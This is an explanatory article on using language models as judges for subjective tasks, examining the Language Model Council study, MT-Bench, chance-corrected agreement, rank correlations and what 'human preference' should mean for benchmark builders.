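# Language models as judges of subjective tasks: panels, the Language Model Council and their validity against human raters

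## Model judges and tasks without a right answer

Language models are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for marking the answers. A short program can mark arithmetic or computer code, because each question comes with an answer key or a test that the code must pass. Advice, fiction and persuasion have no answer key. Since 2023, researchers and companies have increasingly used a second language model, called a model judge, to mark answers to such tasks. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

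A subjective task is one on which informed people can prefer different answers and no outside fact settles which is better. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from an older test of emotional intelligence. Sarah learns that children at school are bullying her younger brother, who begs her not to tell their parents. One possible reply advises her to warn her brother and then tell their parents anyway, since bullying can get worse if the adults don't know about it. Another advises her to keep his secret for now and go with him to a teacher he trusts. A parent, a school counsellor and a fourteen-year-old might choose differently without any of them being wrong. Some replies are still plainly bad, such as telling Sarah to forget about it. A test on a subjective task therefore mixes clear cases with close ones, and the proportion of each greatly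 affects how good a judge appears to be.

The obvious way to mark such replies is to ask people, but this is expensive. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a test of 100 dilemmas needs 19,000 comparisons. Suppose a rater takes three minutes to read a dilemma with two replies and earns €9 an hour, the rate in Zhao and colleagues' study. One opinion on each comparison then takes 950 hours and costs €8,550. Eleven opinions on each, a reasonable number where tastes differ, cost about €94,000, and every new model adds to the total. Zhao and colleagues collected 1,343 ratings from 102 people, and their budget covered only nine of the 20 models they were studying.

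### What a model judge does

A model judge is usually an ordinary chat model given a prompt with judging instructions, the original question, the answers (often labelled A and B) and the required verdict format. The judge writes some reasoning and then a verdict, which a script extracts and counts.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example of a model judging two answers. A user asks what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, and then wants three examples of the effect on daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model with no chat training, repeated three times that the money supply would increase. Vicuna-13B, a version of it trained on conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as the judge, marked the LLaMA answer as repetitive and chose Vicuna's. Few people would dispute that choice,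 but the same procedure would give an equally definite-looking verdict on two sensible replies to Sarah.

The wording of a judge model's instructions matters a good deal. *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, Google's guide for web developers, advises against questions like "Is this motto good?", which leave "good" undefined.

- Score: the judge sees one answer and gives it a mark, for instance out of ten. The work grows only in step with the number of models. Zheng and colleagues caution that scores can miss small differences between two answers, and that they may shift when a different model takes over as judge.
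- Pairwise comparison: the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Small differences are easier to catch this way, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Many benchmarks therefore compare every model with a single reference model. The order and length of the answers can sway the verdict.
- Rubric: the judge checks an answer against a list of criteria. The list can be fixed, or a model can write a new one for each prompt, as with the "adaptive rubrics" in Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, which are pass/fail tests made for the case at hand.

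Rubrics make a verdict easier to inspect, but someone still has to choose the criteria, and the number of criteria can change the verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge a reply that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a ten-year-old. The model found a breach when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it checked the full set of rules, which included that one. Every judge they tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew.

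Zheng and colleagues also tried a remedy that works only for tasks with right answers. GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had it solve the problem first and put its solution into the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. A judge could also write its own reply to Sarah first, but that reply would be another opinion rather than a correct answer to compare against.

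### The MT-Bench result

The case for model judges goes back largely to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. Six models answered them. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie when its verdicts conflicted. They also drew 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

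They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the opening part of the MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Agreement between people, the human ceiling, is the standard for a model judge, and GPT-4 had reached it. Zhao and colleagues, among others, cite the result as evidence that a strong model can stand in for human raters.

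The 85% covers only comparisons in which both judges picked a winner. Ties and inconsistent GPT-4 verdicts, presumably the close calls, make up 484 of the 1,343 votes, over a third. With those votes included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people and to 63% between people, so GPT-4 still does as well as a second person would. Leaving out ties also makes weaker judges look closer to stronger ones. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the older model GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time without ties, close to GPT-4's 87%, but only 54% of the time with ties, compared with 64% for GPT-4.

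Agreement also depended on the contestants, rising from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% where one was far better. The six contestants ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. In other comparisons of closely matched models, agreement is likely to be nearer 70%.

Finally, the prompts covered eight general categories. Maths and coding questions have right answers, and only writing and roleplay are clearly close to Sarah's dilemma, so an average over all eight is weak evidence about subjective tasks. One side result is more relevant to such tasks. When raters had disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something the raters had missed, or its fluent explanation may have swayed them, and the experiment cannot show which.

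### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It means little unless we know how often they would agree by chance. Two raters who choose at random between A and B agree half the time, or a third of the time if a tie is a third equally likely option. Raw agreement is even more misleading when most items deserve the same verdict. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a later part of the same developer guide, describes a test set in which 90% of the items deserve a pass, so a "lazy judge" that passes everything scores 90% without catching any failures.

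Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than luck, and negative for anything worse. Suppose a person and a model judge each choose between A and B on 100 dilemmas:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks A | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Person picks B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
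| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 25 = 80 items. If their choices were independent, both would pick A on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of items and both would pick B on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. For the lazy judge, observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is zero.

Correcting the MT-Bench figures in the same rough way, using the paper's own chance rates of 50% and 33%, turns 85% into 0.70 and 66% into 0.49. Larger and newer studies find similar gaps. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement, with both on a 100-point scale. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias across five judge models, and the best combination reached 71.0% raw agreement and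 a kappa of 0.549.

Google recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 between human experts before anyone tests a model against them, and treats a lower value as a sign that the rubric is too vague. This is sound advice for checking whether a slogan fits a brand, but it can do harm on a truly subjective task. Raters who disagree about Sarah may still understand the instructions. A benchmark builder who rewrites the rubric until they agree ("always prefer the reply that involves an adult") has answered the question that the raters were supposed to answer.

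### Same ranking, different verdicts

Many users of a benchmark care only about the final order of the models. To compare two orders, researchers use a rank correlation, most often Spearman's, which ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. If people rank five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

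A perfect rank correlation can hide a great deal of disagreement. Here are the choices of a person and a judge between models X and Y on ten dilemmas:

| Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Judge | Y | Y | Y | X | X | X | X | X | X | X |

Both raters prefer X to Y on seven of ten dilemmas, so both rank X above Y. But they agree on only four of the dilemmas, fewer than the 5.8 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.43. If they also prefer Y to a third model Z, and X to Z, with the same split and the same low agreement, both rank the models X, Y, Z, and their rank correlation is 1.

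This happens with real data too. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Mehri and Eskenazi on conversational systems in which the rank correlation was perfect while agreement on single items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. Disagreement on single items may be harmless to someone choosing which model to buy, since errors in both directions cancel out over many prompts, but it makes the judge unsuitable for picking the better of two replies for one particular user. A perfect rank correlation is also weaker evidence when there are few models, because three models can come out in the same order by luck one time in six, and nine models one time in 362,880.

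To get from pairwise verdicts to a ranking, most benchmarks use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength s:

chance that i beats j = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

A model of strength 3 beats a model of strength 1 in 3/4 of comparisons. In practice the strengths are unknown, and a program searches for the values that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter. If X beats Y 75% of the time, X is three times as strong as Y. If Y beats Z two-thirds of the time, Y is twice as strong as Z. X is then six times as strong as Z and should beat it in 6/7 of comparisons, about 86%, even if the two were never compared. This lets a benchmark rank all the models by comparing each with a single reference model.

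The inference assumes that quality lies on a single scale, but raters' preferences may not fit one. Raters might prefer model X to Y for its warmth, Y to Z for its practical detail and Z to X for its brevity, each time by 70 to 30. Bradley-Terry would then assign all three models the same strength and wrongly predict a 50-50 split in every pair.

### One judge, a panel or a council

The MT-Bench study used GPT-4 as a single judge, so any biases GPT-4 had directly affected the result. A panel combines the verdicts of several model judges, for example by majority vote. Panels serve different purposes. Zhao and colleagues describe an early design that replaced a large judge with several small ones to save money.

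A panel can also, more loosely, consist of repeated runs of one model. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools for schools handle millions of messages a month, used such panels to reduce false alarms. Only 0.6% of the flags from its automatic checks had pointed to a real failure. The company began showing people a flag only if every run in a panel failed the message. It also softened its rubrics and chose a judge model separately for each check. Precision rose to 49%, and the checks still caught all of the worst failures in a synthetic test set. The company made the three changes together, so these figures don't show how much the panels contributed. Repeated runs can smooth out random variation, but they don't remove a bias built into the model, because it will appear in every run.

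A council is a panel of judges made up of the models being evaluated. In Zhao and colleagues' Language Model Council, 20 models wrote dilemmas, answered them and judged one another's answers. No outside model decides the result, and every judge's own standing depends on it.

### Whose judgement, how well, and with what stake

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that model judges already do work that people used to do in language research, medicine, psychology and social science, but that there is no standard procedure for deciding when this is justified. Anyone who uses a model judge has to establish whose judgement it replaces, how well it does so, and whether it has a conflict of interest.

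The term "human preference" doesn't specify whose judgement a model judge should match. The human raters were graduate students in MT-Bench, anonymous visitors in Chatbot Arena and paid crowd workers in the Language Model Council study. Google tells developers to prefer 30 labels from a specialist to 300 from other people, and notes that a judge built on one expert's labels inherits that expert's biases. The specialist is easy to name when the task concerns a company's brand colours, but in Sarah's case it could be a child psychologist, a parent or someone who was once in her brother's position. A judge that matches one of them may not match the others.

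Google issued guidance in October 2026 on checking how well a model judge performs. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, the company recommends a three-part audit. First, teams should run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary, since large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. Second, they should compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. Third, they should use separate evaluators for separate criteria, so that polished writing does not raise the accuracy score, and have at least two different models judge the same output.

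The comparison with experts matters most, because a judge that always picks the longer reply is perfectly stable and may be useless. Consensus between models is reassuring only if they could have disagreed, and *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) argues for giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. The comparison with experts can also rest on too few items. Google's developer guide suggests 30 to 50 labelled samples for tuning the judge and a "final exam" of 15 to 20 new ones. If a judge agrees with the experts on 16 items out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement runs from about 58% to 92%, so a test of this size can identify a very poor judge but is far too small to choose between two decent ones.

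A model judge may favour its own answers or those of a model from the same family. A less obvious bias can arise when developers have used the judge to improve the system it is scoring. Dietz and colleagues tested this on entries to a 2024 competition for search systems. They had a model judge reorder each system's results and then score them. The judge gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while human assessors gave the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72.

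## How the Language Model Council was run and what it found

Zhao and colleagues ran their council in April and May 2024, published the results that June and presented them in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. In the notes to their later software, they explain that people design all the popular tests that rank language models, and that they wondered whether the models could test one another and decide among themselves which was best.

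The Language Model Council paper calls its procedure democratic, meaning that every model does an equal share of the writing, answering and judging, and that a strong model's vote counts no more than a weak one's. The companies that make the models were not equally represented. OpenAI had four models on the council, Alibaba, Anthropic and Mistral had three each, Cohere, Google and Meta had two each, and Databricks had one. Twelve of the 20 models were American, and the rest came from China, France and Canada.

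The researchers picked the members, looking for widely used models with technical reports, reliable access and good scores on existing benchmarks. They also chose emotional intelligence as the subject, wrote the prompts and selected the reference model. The council is therefore democratic in that its members have equal votes, but the researchers decided what they voted on.

### Writing the dilemmas

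The scenarios came from EmoBench, the older test that includes the one about Sarah and her bullied brother. EmoBench has 200 short, handwritten scenarios based on theories of emotional intelligence. The researchers took 100 of them, and each model expanded five into longer stories. The prompt included a sample story about a man who admits to his wife that he finds her unattractive after plastic surgery. Each story had to be 250 to 350 words long, written in the first person, and end with the question "What should I do in this situation?"

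Expanding a dilemma can also change it. In one EmoBench scenario, Leah has not spoken to her best friend for two weeks after a fight. She misses her friend but is hurt by things said during the fight. Cohere's Command R turned this into the story of a narrator who had insulted her friend's boyfriend, apologised by letter and again on a park bench, and been asked to stay away for a while longer. The original leaves open who should make the first move. In the new version, the narrator is mostly to blame and has already apologised, so there is little to advise except patience. Another model might have kept the blame even, which would have called for a different kind of advice. Dividing the writing among models keeps one model's habits from affecting all 100 dilemmas. The researchers also read every story to check that it suited the test.

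The Language Model Council paper also tested whether GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, would have written better scenario expansions than the council's members. Ten people compared GPT-4o's expansions with those of randomly chosen members, and preferred the members' versions 51% of the time. If everyone finished the twelve-scenario questionnaire, they made 120 choices, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 60%. GPT-4o therefore had no clear advantage over a typical member. This comparison doesn't show whether 20 authors produce a fairer test than one, which would have required building both tests and comparing the rankings.

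### Answering and judging

Each model answered all 100 dilemmas, which gave 2,000 answers. The researchers asked the models how they would respond in conversation to the person facing each dilemma, in at most 250 words. The researchers cut longer answers back to the last complete sentence within the limit.

A trial run on Leah's story shows how close the choices could be. Claude 3 Opus wrote five paragraphs of gentle prose, advising the narrator to respect her friend's need for space and to think about where her jealousy came from. GPT-4o gave much the same advice and also suggested a handwritten note and perhaps a counsellor. It used a numbered list of six points with headings, so a judge would be choosing largely on format.

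In the main run, the judges compared every model's answer with that of the reference model, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-32B, so they never compared those two models directly. Qwen had a useful mix of wins and losses in an earlier trial. A judge first wrote a short comparison, and the prompt suggested considering authenticity, clarity, empathy, actionability and verbosity. The judge then chose one of four verdicts: the first answer was much better, slightly better, slightly worse or much worse than the second. It could not declare a tie. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, to limit position bias.

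The total follows from the design:

- 100 dilemmas × 2 orders = 200 judgements per model per judge
- 200 × 19 models = 3,800 judgements per judge
- 3,800 × 20 judges = 76,000 judgements

Comparing all 190 pairs of models directly would have taken 760,000 judgments. Comparing each model only with a reference model takes a tenth as many, but the ranking then depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption that quality lies on a single scale.

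### The ranking

For the main ranking, the researchers pooled the verdicts of all 20 judges without first taking a majority on each item. The score is an expected win rate, with the reference model at 50. The last two columns below describe each model as a judge. Separability is the share of pairs of models that the judge's verdicts alone could tell apart with confidence. Consistency is how often the judge chose the same answer when the order of the two answers was reversed.

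| Rank | Model | Score | Separability as judge | Consistency as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen-1.5-110B | 65.6 | 62.1% | 67.6% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 59.2 | 60.5% | 50.8% |
| 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | 57.5 | 57.9% | 38.5% |
| 4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 50.6 | 30.5% | 34.8% |
| 5 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| 6 | Qwen-1.5-32B (reference) | 50.0 | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| 7 | Qwen-1.5-72B | 48.7 | 37.9% | 26.9% |
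| 8 | Llama 3 70B | 45.1 | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| 9 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 42.5 | 52.1% | 39.7% |
| 10 | DBRX Instruct | 38.8 | 50.5% | 44.2% |
| 11 | Claude 3 Haiku | 38.6 | 45.3% | 44.2% |
| 12 | Command R+ | 35.6 | 61.1% | 52.9% |
| 13 | Command R | 34.7 | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| 14 | Mixtral 8x7B | 34.4 | 56.8% | 58.6% |
| 15 | Mistral Large | 33.9 | 73.7% | 72.5% |
| 16 | Llama 3 8B | 30.0 | 31.1% | 26.1% |
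| 17 | Mistral Medium | 29.3 | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 18 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.9 | 64.7% | 53.6% |
| 19 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.2 | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 20 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.6 | 60.0% | 52.3% |

If the score is the percentage chance of beating the reference model, Qwen-1.5-110B's score of 65.6 makes it 65.6/34.4 = 1.91 times as strong as the reference, and GPT-4o's score of 59.2 makes it 59.2/40.8 = 1.45 times as strong. Qwen-1.5-110B should then beat GPT-4o in 1.91/(1.91 + 1.45), or 57%, of comparisons. The lead is modest, but the confidence intervals of the two scores (64.4 to 67.4 for Qwen-1.5-110B and 58.0 to 60.9 for GPT-4o) don't overlap.

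The council's order differs sharply from Chatbot Arena's, where GPT-4o was first at the time and Qwen-1.5-110B was twentieth. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Qwen-1.5-110B gained from being compared with a smaller model of its own family. The intervals come from resampling, which can't reveal an advantage that is present in every comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the second-highest Arena rating of the 20, came last in the council's ranking with answers that averaged only 115 words. The ranking stayed broadly the same when the researchers excluded models' judgments of their own answers.

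### Doing the task well and judging it well

Zhao and colleagues found only weak correlations between a model's score for giving advice and any of the judging qualities they measured, so a benchmark builder cannot assume that the top-ranked models would make the best panel. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked last for advice but separated more pairs of contestants than the average judge, which separated 53.3%. Mistral Large ranked fifteenth for advice but separated the most pairs. Qwen-1.5-32B ranked sixth and was the worst judge on both measures.

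Across the 20 models in the table, the Spearman correlation is −0.06 between score and separability and −0.26 between score and consistency. Neither differs reliably from zero. With so few models, the 95% interval for the first correlation is roughly −0.49 to 0.39, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

Separability and consistency also don't measure whether a judge is right. A judge that always preferred the longer answer could be decisive and steady enough to do well on both. The advice scores have a similar weakness, since Gemini 1.5 Pro may have come last more because its answers were short than because it understood people poorly. The study gives good reason not to assume that a strong contestant is a strong judge, but it didn't measure judging skill in its most important sense, agreement with informed people.

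This bears on whether judges' votes should count equally. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2026) also had models judge one another, but on how well their answers fit a written set of values. It combined the verdicts with EigenTrust, a method that gives more weight to judges whom the other judges rate highly. If the council had used such weights, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have lost nearly all its influence because of its short answers, though its record as a judge was above average on both measures. Weighting may make more sense for values, where a model that can't follow a principle may also be bad at spotting a breach of it, but the council's results give it little support for emotional advice.

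### The human study

To test the ranking, the researchers asked people to do the same task, choosing the better of two answers to a dilemma on the same four-point scale. They recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of the 142 people who finished, 102 remained after checks on attention and consistency. To check consistency, the researchers showed two dilemmas twice and dropped people who strongly preferred one answer the first time and the other the second time. They allowed switches between slight preferences, which is sensible because some choices are close and ties aren't allowed.

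The remaining participants gave 1,343 ratings of 120 pairs of answers, about eleven per pair. The reported demographics cover 100 of them: 53 women, 46 men and one non-binary person, with 84 from the United Kingdom and 14 from the United States. All were native English speakers. They also filled in a questionnaire on empathy, but the study did not select them for experience in counselling or similar work. Zhao and colleagues point to PRISM, a dataset in which the ranking of models changed greatly depending on who was asked. Agreement with this mostly British group is therefore weak evidence of how other groups would rank the models.

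The budget covered nine of the 20 models. If the comparisons followed the council's design, eight models were each compared with the reference model on about 15 dilemmas and received about 168 ratings. Each model's win rate would then have a standard error of about four percentage points, even before allowing for the small number of dilemmas. The human ranking is itself an estimate, so neighbouring models could easily change places if the study were repeated.

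### What an agreement of 51.9% means

On single items, the council agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Two human raters agreed 51.9% of the time, and the council's majority verdict agreed with human raters 54.2% of the time. The 20 judges taken separately agreed with them about 52% of the time, and GPT-4o alone did so 51.4% of the time.

What these percentages mean depends on their scale, which the paper leaves unclear. Its method section defines agreement as Cohen's kappa, and counts two verdicts as the same if they favour the same answer, however strongly. The results are in percent, and they could be any of three things:

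| If 51.9% is | Agreement expected by chance | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| the share of verdicts for the same answer | about 50% | kappa of about 0.04 |
| the share of identical verdicts on the four-point scale | 25% or more | kappa of at most 0.36 |
| kappa multiplied by 100 | 0 | the same answer about 76% of the time |

Other figures in the paper suggest that the percentages in the table are shares of verdicts for the same answer rather than kappas. The table puts average agreement among the 20 judges at 56.4%, and an average kappa of 0.56 would be hard to reconcile with the much lower values in the chart of kappas between judges. Those values range from 0.30 to 0.49 among the OpenAI models, which agreed with one another more than any other family did, and are as low as 0.03 within the Qwen family. The researchers also report that GPT-4o departed from the council's majority 18.8%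 of the time, which implies 81% agreement and is close to the 78.6% in the table.

The table is also inconsistent. It lists agreement between GPT-4o and the council's majority as 78.6% in one cell and 56.4% in the matching cell across the diagonal. The lower figure may be a copying error, since it matches the figure for agreement among the 20 judges. Agreement between people and the separate judges appears as both 52.2% and 52.3%, but this difference is harmless.

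On the most likely reading, two people agreed 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. They would agree that often if people split 60 to 40 on every pair of answers, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In MT-Bench, two people chose the same answer 81% of the time when both picked a winner, but those raters could call a tie on close cases, and many of the questions had right answers.

This makes the human ceiling almost useless as a test of the judges. Random guessing would agree with a human rater 50% of the time, less than two points below the ceiling. The majority verdict's 54.2% is only slightly better. Its margin of error would be about 2.7 points if the 1,343 ratings were independent, but they are not fully independent because they cover the same 120 pairs.

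Such weak preferences can still produce a ranking. If model X is preferred to the reference in 60% of ratings and model Y in 40%, about 168 ratings of each are enough to tell X from Y. Zhao and colleagues say they aimed to match the overall ranking, not the spread of individual opinions, so the rank correlation is the fairer test of whether they succeeded.

### Does the council beat every single judge?

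The Spearman correlation between the council's ranking of the nine models and the human ranking was 0.92. For nine models without ties, this correlation equals 1 − Σd²/120, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The sum of squared differences is always even, so the only possible value that rounds to 0.92 is 0.917, which requires a sum of 10. For example, the council would get this result by ranking people's first to ninth choices 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9.

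In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues describe the council as more consistent with people than any individual judge. In the results section, they claim this only for "most individual LLM judges" and note that a few single judges came close. One of them, Databricks' DBRX Instruct, reached 0.917, which is exactly the council's figure unless some models were tied in the rankings.

A small difference would have meant little anyway, because nine models are so few. An approximate 95% interval for the council's correlation comes from Fisher's method, which converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly constant:

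- z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.92)/(1 − 0.92)) = 1.589
- standard error = 1/√(9 − 3) = 0.408
- interval for z = 1.589 ± 1.96 × 0.408, or 0.789 to 2.389
- converted back to a correlation: 0.66 to 0.98

The method suits ordinary correlations better than rank correlations, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider. Two smaller panels drawn from the council achieved 0.88, which is well inside the interval. If people had rated all 20 models and the correlation had still been 0.92, the interval would have narrowed to about 0.81 to 0.97.

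DBRX Instruct's tie with the council doesn't prove that one judge is as good as 20, because the best few of 20 single judges will look good partly by luck. DBRX Instruct doesn't otherwise stand out. It was tenth at giving advice, and it changed its verdict in more than half of the comparisons when the answers swapped places. Nobody could have known to choose it before seeing the human ratings. Pooling the judges removes the need to choose one, and it separated 90.5% of pairs of models, against 50.5% for DBRX Instruct. The evidence supports the council as a safe choice when nobody knows which judge to trust, but not the stronger claim in the abstract.

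Zhao and colleagues also compared the council with other benchmarks, and the gap in agreement with human raters looks much larger here. Chatbot Arena's ranking of the nine models correlated at only 0.48 with the human ranking. But Arena users had asked about a wide range of subjects, including programming and travel, while the council and the human raters had judged answers to the same set of dilemmas.

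To make the comparison fairer, the researchers used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to search 33,000 public Arena prompts for ones useful in testing emotional intelligence. It found 2,680, including one that asked why the user's parent had not invited them to the wedding. The nine models answered 100 of these prompts, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers against those of the same reference model. The correlation with the human ranking rose only to 0.52. Using prompts on a similar subject was evidently not enough to match the council's correlation, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the narrowness of their own task may be the main reason the council's figure was so high. However, the result is harder to interpret because this test used a single small model as judge, while the council had 20 models.

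This comparison is also limited by having only nine models. The interval for Chatbot Arena's correlation of 0.48 runs from about −0.27 to 0.87 and overlaps the council's. The difference could still be real, particularly as both correlations use the same human ranking, but its size is very uncertain.

Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau can give different values for the same two rankings, so figures from different studies are directly comparable only if they use the same measure. The researchers report both. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example order above, 32 of the 36 pairs match and four are reversed, so Kendall's tau is (32 − 4)/36 = 0.78, while Spearman's correlation is 0.92. A council with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 could therefore be as close to its human raters as this one.

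### Stated limits and later work

Zhao and colleagues tested one task, in English, with a single reply to each dilemma. Real support usually takes a conversation, in which the adviser can ask follow-up questions. The human raters were also judging other people's invented dilemmas, and the researchers accept that an outsider may not be able to judge fully what would help someone in a conflict.

The researchers expect the test-writing stage to be the hardest to carry over to other tasks. It worked here because EmoBench supplied the seeds, and they leave open whether models could write a meaningful test for a narrow subject without such help. Someone who already has a fixed set of questions can skip this stage or give it to one strong model. The voting carries over more easily, but equal votes don't guarantee fairness, since bias from the choice of reference model affects every vote. The researchers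 suggest using several reference models.

The design also assumes that models don't remember their earlier answers. A person would recognise an answer they had written, but the models in the study started each judgement afresh. If that changes, Zhao and colleagues expect that excluding models from grading their own answers may become the default.

The models all date from May 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is now of historical interest. The run is also difficult to repeat exactly, because companies can change closed models without notice, and Together, which had supplied Qwen-1.5-32B, replaced it with a newer version. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, only 13 of the 20 models gave the same verdict every time in a preliminary test.

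The researchers have published the dilemmas, answers and votes, and do not plan to update them. They have also released a software library, lm-council, which contains their analysis and lets anyone run a council of current models. In its basic example, the user supplies the prompts, so the models answer and judge but no longer write the test. On the Language Model Council website, *Consensus-driven LLM Evaluation*, the researchers call the 2024 study their "initial research". According to an undated SourcePulse listing, *lm-council by machine-theory*, the code had not changed for about seven months.

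A better-known program has almost the same name. Language Log's *LLM Council* describes a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that sends a user's question to several models, has them review and rank one another's replies, and then has a "Chairman" model write the final answer. The tool uses mutual review to answer a single user, not to produce a benchmark.

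## Which subjective tasks a model judge can take over

In the Language Model Council study, two people comparing the same replies picked the same winner only about half the time. On items like these, there is no single human verdict for a model judge to match. Before choosing a judge, a benchmark builder has to decide whether its verdicts should represent the majority's preference, an expert's verdict, the spread of opinion or one user's taste.

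### Four targets for one dilemma

Suppose 100 people read two replies to Sarah. Sixty prefer reply A, which tells her to involve her parents, and 40 prefer reply B, which tells her to go to a teacher with her brother. The right output depends on the target:

| Target | Right output |
|---|---|
| The majority's preference | A |
| An expert's verdict | Whatever a child psychologist, say, concludes, which could be B |
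| The spread of opinion | 60% A, 40% B |
| One user's taste | A for some users, B for others |

The target also determines how to score the judge. Suppose 60% of readers choose A and the rest choose B. A judge that always answers A matches the majority and agrees with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. A judge that answers A in 60% of its runs and B in the rest reproduces the readers' split exactly, but it agrees with a randomly chosen reader only 52% of the time, as often as two readers agree with each other. The agreement rate therefore favours the first judge even when the target is the split.

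A builder who wants to know how readers divide between A and B should ask the judge what percentage would choose A, then score that estimate by squared error, counting each reader's choice of A as 1 and of B as 0. If 60% of readers choose A, a judge that answers 100% has an average squared error of 0.40, while one that answers 60% has an error of 0.24, the lowest possible.

The human ceiling on this item is 52%, so the judge that always answers A beats it just by matching the majority answer. A score above the ceiling doesn't show that a judge understands the dilemma better than people.

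Experts and lay readers can prefer opposite texts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, competed with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers and 131 lay people then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while the lay judges preferred the AI text. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the writers mentioned narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. The writers were judging work from their own circle, which may have shared their tastes, but they preferred the AI passage 62% of the time after the researchers had trained the models on each author's complete works.

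*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies with a similar divide. Ordinary readers preferred AI texts to human ones in two studies, while literary experts preferred the human texts in two others. A judge that matches "human preference" in fiction therefore has to agree more with one of these groups and less with the other.

### Creative writing

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction to prompts, and counts the story with more upvotes as the better one. The pairs are balanced for length and include only those in which the winner was posted later, so the winner never had more time to collect votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ready-made judges tested, picked the winner 73% of the time. Small models trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%.

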